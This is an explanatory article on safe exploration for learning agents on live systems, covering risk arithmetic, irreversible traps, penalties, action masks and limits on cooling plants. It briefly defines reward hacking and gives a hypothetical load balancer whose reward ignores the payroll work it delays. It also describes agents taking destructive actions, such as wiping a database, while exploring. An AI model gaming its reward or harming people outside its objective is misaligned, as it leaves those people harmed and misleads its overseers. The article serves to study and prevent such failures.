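# Safe exploration in deployed learning agents: guardrails, simulators and learning on live traffic

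## Background: how an agent learns by trial on a running system

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program learn by trial and error while keeping the errors tolerable. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, observes a system, acts on it and learns from the results, without anyone supplying the correct answers. A bad action in a video game loses points, but one in a web service answering real requests, a cooling plant or a company's database can do much more harm, and some of the damage may be permanent.

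### The learning loop

A load balancer illustrates the parts of the problem well because its job is simple. When a website keeps the same data on several servers, the load balancer decides which server gets each request. It also sets a timeout. If no reply arrives before the timeout expires, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server and uses whichever reply arrives first. Engineers call this a hedged request. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) framed this job as a learning problem with the standard components.

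The state is what the agent observes at the moment of decision: here, the length of the queue at each server, plus a record of which servers have already received this request. The action is a pair, one server and one timeout from a preset list. Ten servers and five timeouts would give fifty possible actions. After each action comes a reward, a single number that scores how things are going. Mao and colleagues define the reward at step i as

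r_i = −(t_i − t_{i−1}) × M_i

where t_i is the clock time at step i and M_i is the number of requests still unfinished. If 10 milliseconds pass between two decisions while 40 requests are waiting, the reward is −0.4 request-seconds. Every unfinished request adds its bit of waiting to each interval until its answer arrives, so the rewards add up to the total response time with a minus sign in front. An agent that maximises the sum is therefore minimising how long users wait. Meanwhile the queues have changed, partly through the agent's action and partly through new traffic. That is the next state, and the loop starts again.

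The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action. Here it is a neural network that takes in the queue lengths and produces a probability for each action. The agent learns by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions with better consequences become more likely.

Mathematicians describe the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum

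r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This matters because an action can look good now and do harm later. Sending a request to an almost full server earns no immediate penalty of its own, but it lengthens a queue that later requests will have to sit in.

The load balancer fits the Markov assumption only roughly, because the state that Mao and colleagues chose doesn't include how fast requests are arriving or which servers have slowed down. If traffic doubles, the same action at the same queue lengths leads to a different next state. In effect T has changed, so what the agent learned before no longer fits the system, and it has to explore again, this time while serving real users.

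### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose the agent has nearly always used a timeout of 50 milliseconds and collects decent rewards. A timeout of 20 milliseconds might do better, but the agent will never find out by continuing to use 50. Using the action that currently looks best is called exploitation, and trying another action to learn its result is called exploration. An agent that only exploits can stay with a mediocre action forever, while one that only explores never uses what it learns to choose better actions.

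The simplest compromise is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently rates best. With ε at 0.05, one request in twenty goes to a random server with a random timeout, however long that server's queue is.

The usual measure of how much reward an agent loses while learning is regret, the difference between the reward it collected and the reward the best policy would have collected over the same period. Regret is a sum, so a thousand requests delayed by 10 milliseconds each count the same as one request delayed by ten seconds, and a low total can still include one very bad moment.

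The harm a trial can do also depends on when it happens. Mao and colleagues explain that under light load, a short timeout with many hedged copies is sensible because the copies get around a slow server. Under heavy load, the copies overwhelm the servers. An experiment that only wastes spare capacity at night could therefore take down the service at noon.

### Before and after deployment

A live system, also called production, is the running system that serves real users or controls real equipment. Engineers commonly test changes to it first on a staging environment, a copy that real users do not depend on. A simulator is a looser copy, a program that imitates the system's behaviour and may not include any servers. An agent can make mistakes in either one with little harm, which is useful to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

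An agent trained before deployment learns by trial on a copy of the system, or from recorded data, and reaches the live system with its policy already formed. Engineers may then freeze its weights. An agent that learns after deployment keeps changing in response to results on the live system. The literature often calls the first approach "offline" and the second "online", but "offline" has more than one meaning, so an offline agent may have made millions of simulated trials or none. Mao and colleagues use the word for training in a simulator, while *SOL* (2022), a paper on learning agents inside cloud platforms, uses it for training a central model on data from all the machines.

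Mistakes do much less harm on a copy of the system, but Mao and colleagues still see reasons to let an agent learn on the live one. They argue that no training run can cover every change in workload, and that a policy trained on a mixture of workloads will do worse on each than a policy fitted to it. Their evidence is a proof of concept in a load-balancing environment with ten servers, which supports the argument but doesn't establish how large the loss would be in a commercial data centre.

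In *SOL*, the obstacle to using a central model is network delay, which limits how often machines can consult the model or engineers can update it. Some decisions inside a cloud machine, such as reassigning processor cores, are made every few milliseconds, using measurements taken every few tens of microseconds. Learning on the machine itself removes the network delay, but that machine is also running customers' workloads.

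Users are also hard to simulate. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool built on language models, trains its Composer model mainly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026) wrote that the computer running the model's commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. A staging environment can reproduce the computer very closely and still leave out the user. They decided to train on real users' reactions as well.

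### Updating, retrying and merely acting

People say that many kinds of deployed agents "learn from experience", but they can mean very different things by it. We can distinguish these meanings by asking what has changed in the agent afterward.

Cursor updates the weights of its model, Composer, in repeated cycles. Each cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, the training system adjusts all the weights, and tests check the new version for any serious loss of ability. If it passes, the company releases it to users and the cycle begins again. Jackson and colleagues report that a cycle takes about five hours. Cycles are short so that the data comes from the version being trained, or one close to it, because training on an older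 version's behaviour is harder to do well. The resulting changes also reach users who had no part in the sessions that led to them.

A language-model agent can also get better at a task without any change to its weights. Such an agent is a large language model that acts by calling software tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents attempted a task, received feedback on the result, wrote a comment on what had gone wrong, and read that comment before the next attempt. The comments are stored in a memory, and an agent loses its improvement if that memory is deleted. Agents using this method did significantly better than a baseline agent at coding, language reasoning and tasks that require a sequence of decisions.

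Those results come from settings where a failed attempt does little harm. *MDForge* (2026), a paper on agents that design molecular simulations, points out that researchers have typically tested this family of methods on benchmarks where a trial takes seconds to minutes, such as question answering or small programs with automatic tests. In molecular simulation, each trial takes hours on graphics processors and returns a single number at the end. Even there, a failed attempt wastes only computing time. On a production database, an agent's first attempt may alter the data that its second attempt needs.

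Updating and retrying can overlap, because notes an agent writes for its next try can later be used to update its weights. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) proposes training models on the explanations they write about their own past attempts.

An agent that only acts does not learn by trial. A load balancer with frozen weights, for example, sends requests to servers all day without changing how it chooses between them. It can still do harm, for example when traffic is unlike anything in its training, but that harm does not result from an attempt to learn.

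Freezing the model ends, or nearly ends, the load balancer's exploration on the live system. A frozen policy that picks actions by chance will still sometimes take an odd one, but it doesn't learn from the result. A language-model agent can still explore after its weights are frozen, by running an unfamiliar command to see what happens. The command has the same effect on the database whether or not the weights are ever updated, so a safeguard that applies only to the training process will miss it.

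### Where the problem got its name

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the phrase "safe exploration" into alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The paper was meant to move the discussion of AI accidents from speculation about superintelligence to problems that people could run experiments on. It listed five: negative side effects, reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure), oversight that takes too much time or money to apply often, safe exploration, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

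Of the problems on that list, side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Safe exploration can be a problem even when the objective is entirely correct, because an agent that does not yet know what its actions do can still cause an accident. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A perfect reward function would score that experiment very badly, but only after the robot had tried it.

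Amodei and colleagues also noted that common exploration methods, such as epsilon-greedy, do nothing to avoid such dangers. They suspected that more sophisticated methods could be worse, because an agent that follows one exploratory plan over many steps can do more harm than one that acts at random.

They acknowledged that the problem was not new, calling it "arguably the most studied" of the five and referring readers elsewhere for a full review. In an earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) considered tasks such as hovering a helicopter, where epsilon-greedy exploration may crash the aircraft repeatedly. They objected that an agent with no prior knowledge must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, which on real equipment means having the accident. Their method starts from a controller that is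 already safe, if mediocre, and tries small random variations on its actions.

The same two researchers, García and Fernández (2015), then surveyed the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning is different from safety during deployment. A helicopter controller may fly perfectly once trained but have wrecked a dozen helicopters during training, which a score taken only at the end would not show.

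Their survey sorts the methods into two branches. One changes what the agent tries to maximise. An example they take from Matthias Heger's 1994 work shows why, using a small decision problem with two policies. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first because it returns one more unit on average, even though its worst outcome is 44 + 2γ, compared with 310 + 2γ for the second. A learner that maximises its worst case picks the second policy, though the survey reports that a learner of this kind was extremely pessimistic in a later test.

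The other branch keeps the same goal and changes how the agent explores, using demonstrations, advice from a teacher or an estimate of risk. The agent has to be warned of danger by something other than its own trials, though a little information may be enough. Amodei and colleagues observe that a person who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

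Engineers have several ways to supply that knowledge, or to limit the damage where they lack it. They can forbid actions in advance with masks and fixed limits, or with permission rules if the agent works through software tools. A shield can check each action against a model of its consequences, and a simple trusted controller or a person can take over near danger. Engineers can also train the agent under a risk budget. They can move much of the trial and error to simulators and staging environments, as long as these stay separate from the live system, and replace some of it with learning from recorded data. The agent can then learn whatever still requires live traffic in small steps that the engineers can reverse.

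## Why unrestricted trial fails on a live system

Suppose an agent on a live system has 100 actions to choose from and one of them is catastrophic. Perhaps it wipes a database. The agent explores by the epsilon-greedy rule with ε at 0.05, so on one step in twenty it picks an action at random. The chance that it picks the catastrophic one on any given step is

0.05 × 1/100 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The chance of getting through n steps without picking it is (1 − 0.0005)^n, which is 61% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. Over 10,000 steps, then, the agent takes the catastrophic action with a probability of 99.3%. A load balancer that handles 100 requests a second gets through 10,000 steps in 100 seconds.

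Lowering ε only delays a catastrophic pick. At 0.005, the chance of one reaches the same 99.3% after 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. Engineers can also shrink ε over time, for example to 1/t at step t, which lowers the chance of a catastrophic pick in the first million steps to about 13%. But the agent then has the same 13% chance of trying each of the other 99 actions, so it will probably never have tried the one that would have improved the service.

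It takes far longer to show that an action is safe than to stumble on an unsafe one. Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures in n uses would be (1 − p)^n. This falls to 0.05 when n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p at 1/10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 uses without a failure.

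Random exploration reaches any particular action once in 2,000 steps, so 30,000 uses would take 60 million steps, or about a week at 100 requests a second. The rule also holds only if all the uses are alike, so engineers would learn very little about how a short timeout performs at noon from 30,000 clean uses at night.

### Why a penalty does not prevent the first accident

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains why a huge negative reward for catastrophe does not protect a model-free learner, which estimates the worth of each action directly from the rewards it has received and has no model to predict what the action will do. However large the penalty, it arrives only after the action, as with the cleaning robot's wet mop. An agent with no prior knowledge therefore has to try that action, or a similar one, before the penalty can affect its estimates.

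The condition "no prior knowledge" holds only partly for a language-model agent. It has read about commands that delete files and may avoid one it has never run, but it has probably read nothing about a company's internal scripts.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a penalty would keep agents from repeating an accident. They used three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen in Pong or dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents with no safeguard caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers then set a penalty larger than anything an agent could win in a whole episode, so that a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but continued to cause some.

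In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on newer data. An agent that has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. As its weights drift, it goes back and has to learn to avoid the area again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described the same cycle in deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action and commonly train on a store of recent experience. Once old disasters drop out of the store, nothing in the training data keeps the network's estimates low for the actions that led to them. Keeping every experience doesn't solve this, because the disasters become a vanishingly small share of the data. Even on a toy problem with two actions and a state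 described by a single number, the network kept returning to the catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts danger and trains on a permanent store of dangerous states. This helps an agent avoid repeating an accident, but the agent fills that store by having accidents, so the method doesn't prevent the first one, whatever the size of the network. The experiments used games and networks that are now old and small, so they don't show how often a current system would forget dangerous states.

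### Systems that cannot go back

A typical mathematical guarantee in reinforcement learning is that regret will be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. One might hope to pick an algorithm with such a guarantee and let it run.

Most of these guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An agent in such a world can simply favour whatever it has tried least, because mistakes only waste time. The R-MAX algorithm does this by adding a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every action whose result it does not yet know well. But a crashed helicopter cannot return to its earlier state, and Moldovan and Abbeel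 observed that ergodicity rarely holds in practice, although researchers present it as a harmless technicality.

Average rewards can also hide the problem. In an example from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a robot earns an average of about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one. The safe route earns more in the long run because a robot that takes it can keep operating indefinitely.

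Moldovan and Abbeel proposed to define safety as keeping the ability to return. The agent starts from a home state and explores under one policy. At a random moment, the recall time, it stops exploring and switches to a second policy whose only job is to get it home. The exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

With δ at 0.98, the agent accepts at most a 2% chance of being stranded. That probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about how the system works, so a single return policy must work for every version of the system that the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent has two maps, each equally likely to be right, and the way back runs through a different room on each. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one it is, so going ahead is unsafe.

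Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition, which a computer can check efficiently but which rules out some safe policies.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using height measurements taken from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. Ordinary exploration soon did exactly that. The researchers measured how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

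| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The careful rovers learned more because they stayed mobile. Among them, those that accepted more risk learned more, and at a δ of 1 safe exploration was impossible. The simulation covered only one patch of ground. The rover also had a rough map before it started and could measure slopes from a distance, advantages that agents on live systems often lack. An agent with an unfamiliar database command may have to run it to see its effect.

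### Two doors

Without a map or a view ahead, the agent faces a problem that no algorithm can solve. For example, it may be in a corridor with two doors. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 on every step forever, and behind the other it will receive 0 forever. It cannot come back through either door. The corridor gives a reward of ½ per step and looks the same whichever door is the good one.

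Over T steps the best policy earns T. An agent that never leaves the corridor avoids the bad door but loses T/2 compared with that policy. An agent that opens a door straight away loses nothing if it guesses right and T if it guesses wrong, which averages T/2 over the two possible arrangements. Waiting doesn't help: after k steps in the corridor the agent has lost k/2, and then it loses either 0 or T − k, so the average is

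k/2 + (T − k)/2 = T/2

once more. Tossing a coin between these strategies gives the same average again. Every possible agent therefore loses at least T/2 in one of the two arrangements. Its regret grows in proportion to time, and no amount of computing power changes that, because the corridor contains nothing to compute with.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a standard example in which a system's first output sends it to "heaven" or "hell". No single system can do well both when a given output leads to heaven and when it leads to hell. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version closer to everyday operation. Action a gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent sticks to it, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment, and an agent with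 no prior knowledge cannot tell which environment it is in until it has acted. The zero-reward state is a trap, meaning that the system cannot return from it to normal operation. Kosoy formally defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time.

Any guarantee has to address this example. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways of doing so. The most common approach is to assume that the agent can make up for every error later. Some researchers instead give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, and a few let it ask a person for help.

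Some measures of an agent's performance implicitly assume that errors are recoverable. They compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent permanently stuck in a state where every action is equally bad then counts as a success, because it could not choose better. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* defends a measure of this sort as fairer, since an agent should not be blamed too much for one wrong decision made with too little information. That is reasonable for grading an algorithm, but a company that has lost its customer records needs a measure that counts the loss. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees of this kind, if they are meant for a sufficiently general class of environments, end up entering every trap they encounter.

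*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) covers a learner that cannot ask for help in a setting where a single action can do irreparable harm. It contains two impossibility results and an algorithm that achieves sublinear regret by acting cautiously. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs that stays fixed over time, but live traffic changes by the hour.

### Agents that must try everything

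A learner might still be safe if it aimed lower than sublinear regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined one of the weakest promises a learner can make, the lenient kind of scoring just described. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, as time goes on,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1. Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π is the future reward the agent can expect under its policy π, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Mistakes in the past don't count against the agent. But it has to keep this promise in every computable environment, which means every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

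The proof also assumes that, in the agent's actual world, no course of action leads to almost the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Suppose the agent has tried some plan twelve times and given it up. We can describe a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen but in which the thirteenth attempt unlocks maximum reward for ever. The agent's guarantee covers that world too. If the agent never makes the thirteenth attempt, it falls permanently short of the best it could do there, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to make the attempt, then a fourteenth for the same reason, and so on without end.

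That applies to dangerous plans as well. If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as it did for the agent with 100 actions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. They regard incapacitation as a great loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time.

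The theorem has no time limit, so it doesn't give the probability that an agent will be destroyed within a year, or even within a million years. It also doesn't cover agents that aren't guaranteed to approach optimal behavior, which include most agents that companies run. For example, an engineer who freezes a policy after training gives up that guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring by itself. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that the date never comes. The agent discounts each later reward by a factor of 0.9 and weights the possible dates by their probability. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth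 at most about 0.455, so it stops, even though it may then miss the higher reward forever. Whether it stops early enough to avoid a real disaster depends on its initial beliefs.

The operator of a live system may also welcome an "incapacitated" agent. A load balancer without permission to delete database tables, for example, can still do its job. Cohen and colleagues make a similar allowance for a chess program that has no way to destroy itself.

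### Harm outside the reward, and harm that stops the learning

In the examples so far, the reward at least reflected the damage. On a live system, some of the harm can fall on people whose losses the reward doesn't measure. Mao and colleagues note that other workloads on the same servers can slow the load balancer's requests. The load balancer's hedged requests can also slow those workloads. If a payroll program shares the servers, each extra copy of a request may delay the payroll a little, but the reward counts only the load balancer's own unfinished requests. The agent would learn to send the copies whenever they shortened its own queue, and its regret could fall to zero while the payroll ran late every month.

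More experience doesn't correct this, because the agent learns from experience only through the reward. The same problem also weakens the rule of three, because the count includes only recorded failures. If nobody is timing the payroll, delays won't be recorded, and thirty thousand uses without a recorded failure may still include some.

Other damage shows up in the reward but prevents the agent from learning from it. Mao and colleagues warn that a learning scheduler may build up a backlog of requests it can never clear, and that such mistakes can inhibit further learning. When they suddenly changed the workload in their ten-server test environment, an agent with no fallback made the system collapse.

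Suppose the servers can complete 1,000 requests a second and users send 900. The agent tries a short timeout that causes it to copy one request in five, so 1,080 now arrive each second and the queue grows by 80. After an hour, 288,000 requests are waiting. If the agent then stops sending copies, the servers have 100 requests a second to spare and need 48 minutes to catch up. If user traffic has meanwhile risen to 1,000 a second, the queue will not shrink until traffic falls.

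During this time, when telling good choices from bad matters most, the agent learns almost nothing. With 288,000 requests waiting and 10 milliseconds between decisions, its reward is about −2,880 request-seconds whatever it does, and sending one request to a better server barely changes that total.

### When a system has few traps

Engineers can fairly object that most mistakes on a live system can be undone. A badly routed request is over in a second or two, servers restart, and companies keep backups. Mao and colleagues state that in systems built around queues, if the effect of each action eventually disappears and the system is not overloaded, a simple policy that keeps the servers busy can bring it back to a safe state. In such a system, the assumption that every error is recoverable may be close to the truth, and small trials on live traffic become a reasonable way to learn.

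Engineers can't rely on this just because disasters have been rare. A history without disasters supports only as much confidence as the rule of three allows, and it covers only the actions that people or earlier software chose, while an exploring agent takes others.

Operators need to know how to recover from anything the agent can do, including by repeating an action. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that a single action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, so checking each action once is not enough. The recovery method also has to work in the state the agent leaves behind. For example, a backup does not help if the agent's credentials allow it to delete the backup.

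Recovery time matters too. A database that takes six hours to restore is not in a trap by the formal definition, but its users have no service for those six hours. Kosoy's bound on regret includes a separate term for how bad a non-fatal error can be, and the bound rises with that term. Restoring the system also doesn't recall an email that the agent sent to customers or compensate someone who missed a deadline because of the outage.

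Unrestricted trial is unsafe even when traps are rare. If a controller has a million possible settings, only one of them a trap, and ε is still 0.05, the agent will pick the trap once every 20 million steps on average. At 1,000 decisions a second, that is less than six hours. Knowing where the traps are is much more useful than knowing how few there are, because engineers can forbid a known trap and let the agent try the other settings.

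## Removing dangerous actions in advance: masks and fixed limits

If engineers know that an action is dangerous, they can remove it before the agent tries it. For an agent that picks from a fixed set of actions, they usually use an action mask, a list of the actions the agent may not choose. Software outside the policy recomputes the list in each state, so an agent may be allowed to shut down a server at night but not at noon.

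### How a mask changes the probabilities

A policy network gives each action a score, which can be any number. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(score of a) / (the sum of e^(score) over all actions)

Suppose four actions have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 20.09, which add up to about 31.2, so the agent picks the fourth action 64% of the time. If engineers know that the fourth action would overload a server, the mask replaces its score with minus infinity. Its exponential becomes 0, and the total falls to about 11.1.

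| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Score with the mask | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Probability with the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

The permitted actions keep their relative probabilities, so the first is still about 2.7 times as likely as the second. In practice, programmers use a very large negative number instead of negative infinity, which has the same effect.

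For the earlier agent with 100 actions, masking the one that wipes the database cuts the chance of picking it from 1 in 2,000 per step to zero, as long as random picks also come only from the other 99. Unlike a penalty, the mask works before the first accident.

### Learning under a mask

Many agents learn by the policy gradient. After an action, the training algorithm shifts the scores in the direction

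G × ∇ log π(a)

where G is the return that followed. For a softmax policy, the gradient for the chosen action's own score is 1 minus its probability, and for any other score it is minus that action's probability. If the masked agent above picks the first action, the gradient is (0.33, −0.24, −0.09, 0). A good return raises the first score and lowers the next two, while the fourth stays where it is.

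Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the gradient still points towards a better policy even though a rule outside the network has altered these probabilities. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's weights, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The agent therefore learns to do as well as it can with the actions the mask allows.

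Programmers have to use the masked probabilities in the gradient as well as when picking actions. When Huang and Ontañón used the unmasked probabilities in the gradient, the policy changed much more sharply at each update. On their largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with correct masking.

They ran these tests in a simplified strategy game, where an agent earned a point each time its worker harvested a resource or brought one back to base. For every order, the agent had to name the square of the unit it was commanding, and usually only two squares held a unit it could use. A random guess is right 2 times in 16 on a 4 × 4 map but only 2 times in 576 on a 24 × 24 map. Some agents had a mask over the useless squares. Others could name any square but lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for an invalid order. The average scores over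 four runs, taking the best penalty size for each map, were:

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

An invalid order in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment measured learning rather than safety. Its results are still a reason to be wary of relying on a large penalty. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, while agents with a penalty of 1 scored nothing, apparently because the larger penalty discouraged them from exploring at all.

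Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, have since explained why training without a mask goes badly. One of their test games, Craftax, has 43 actions, including one for going down a staircase. That action is useless everywhere else, so training keeps lowering its score. Because the same weights produce the scores in every state, the score also falls for staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. They prove that, under stated conditions, the action's probability when the agent first gets to a staircase is at most

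e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every training step. In Craftax, the probability fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The unmasked agents did recover, and their final score of 43.9 was close to the masked agents' 45.6. In a game, then, the mask mainly saves time, but on a live system that is time during which the agent is making mistakes.

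When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the exact masks in the same experiments, the Craftax agents' score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, a worse result than the last column of the table shows. A masked network gets no training signal about forbidden actions, so it never learns to recognise when they are forbidden. Engineers therefore have to keep the mask on after training and plan for failures in the software that computes it.

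One remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as well. Agents using predicted masks scored 43.2, and the predictions were 99% accurate. This accuracy is good enough for a game, but an engineer who wants to prevent an agent from wiping a database needs a rule that software can compute exactly.

### Ranges and rate limits

Many settings on real equipment are continuous. A cooling agent chooses set-points, which are target values such as 44°F for chilled water, and simpler controllers then try to hold them. Engineers can't list every forbidden number, so they set a lowest value L, a highest value U and a largest change d per step. If the last set-point was p, the next one must lie between

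max(L, p − d) and min(U, p + d)

If the allowed range is 40 to 52°F, the set-point can change by at most 1°F per step, and the last set-point was 44°F, the agent can choose anything from 43 to 45°F. Reaching 50°F takes at least six steps, or half an hour if the agent acts every five minutes, which gives operators time to notice a problem.

Software also needs a rule for proposals outside the limits. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a paper on running data centres with learned controllers, replaces each such proposal with the nearest permitted action. This is simple, but if the upper limit is 45, proposals of 46 and 50 both become 45, so the agent can't learn any difference between them.

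Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe methods that avoid this. Their "ray mask" shrinks the whole range of proposals to fit inside the permitted one:

new action = c + (λ_permitted / λ_full) × (a − c)

Here a is the proposal and c is the centre of the permitted range. The two λs are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the permitted range and to the edge of the full range. With a centre of 44, the permitted edge is 1 away and the full edge is 8 away. A proposal of 50 becomes 44 + (1/8) × 6 = 44.75, and 48 becomes 44.5, so different proposals still give different results.

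The method also works when the safe range of one setting depends on another setting, as with the thrusts of a drone's rotors. In four simulated control tasks, agents using three versions of continuous masking learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a mask. The permitted region must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it, so the method doesn't work for a plant with two safe operating zones and a dangerous one between them.

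### Learning on live cooling plants

Cooling is a good test of fixed limits because several companies have let agents learn on the real equipment. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google gave an agent with little prior knowledge control of temperatures and airflow on the server floor of a large data centre, and had it explore within narrow ranges. After a few hours of exploration, the agent regulated the floor safely and more efficiently than the existing PID controllers, simple feedback controllers that correct the gap between a measurement and its target. According to the University of Waterloo's lecture slides on the paper, *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, it also cost less to run than controllers built from non-exploratory data, evidently because the experiments had produced information that ordinary operation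 did not.

In the same year, Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling at several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. An earlier version had only made recommendations to staff. Google reported that these recommendations had cut cooling energy by about 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics later faulted this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

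According to ITWeb, the autonomous version reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre then verifies the actions locally. This second check is valuable because it can still work if the central software's list of limits has a bug. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms. Energy savings rose from 12% at first to around 30% after nine months, according to an article on MacSurfer, a news aggregator.

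Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave a much fuller account of a system they called similar to Google's. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts theirs as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's, for want of a public primary source.) Their agent ran the chiller plants, the machinery that cools a building's water, at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings. Some of the ranges at one site were:

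| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Chiller water temperature | 40–52°F |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chillers running | 0–3 |

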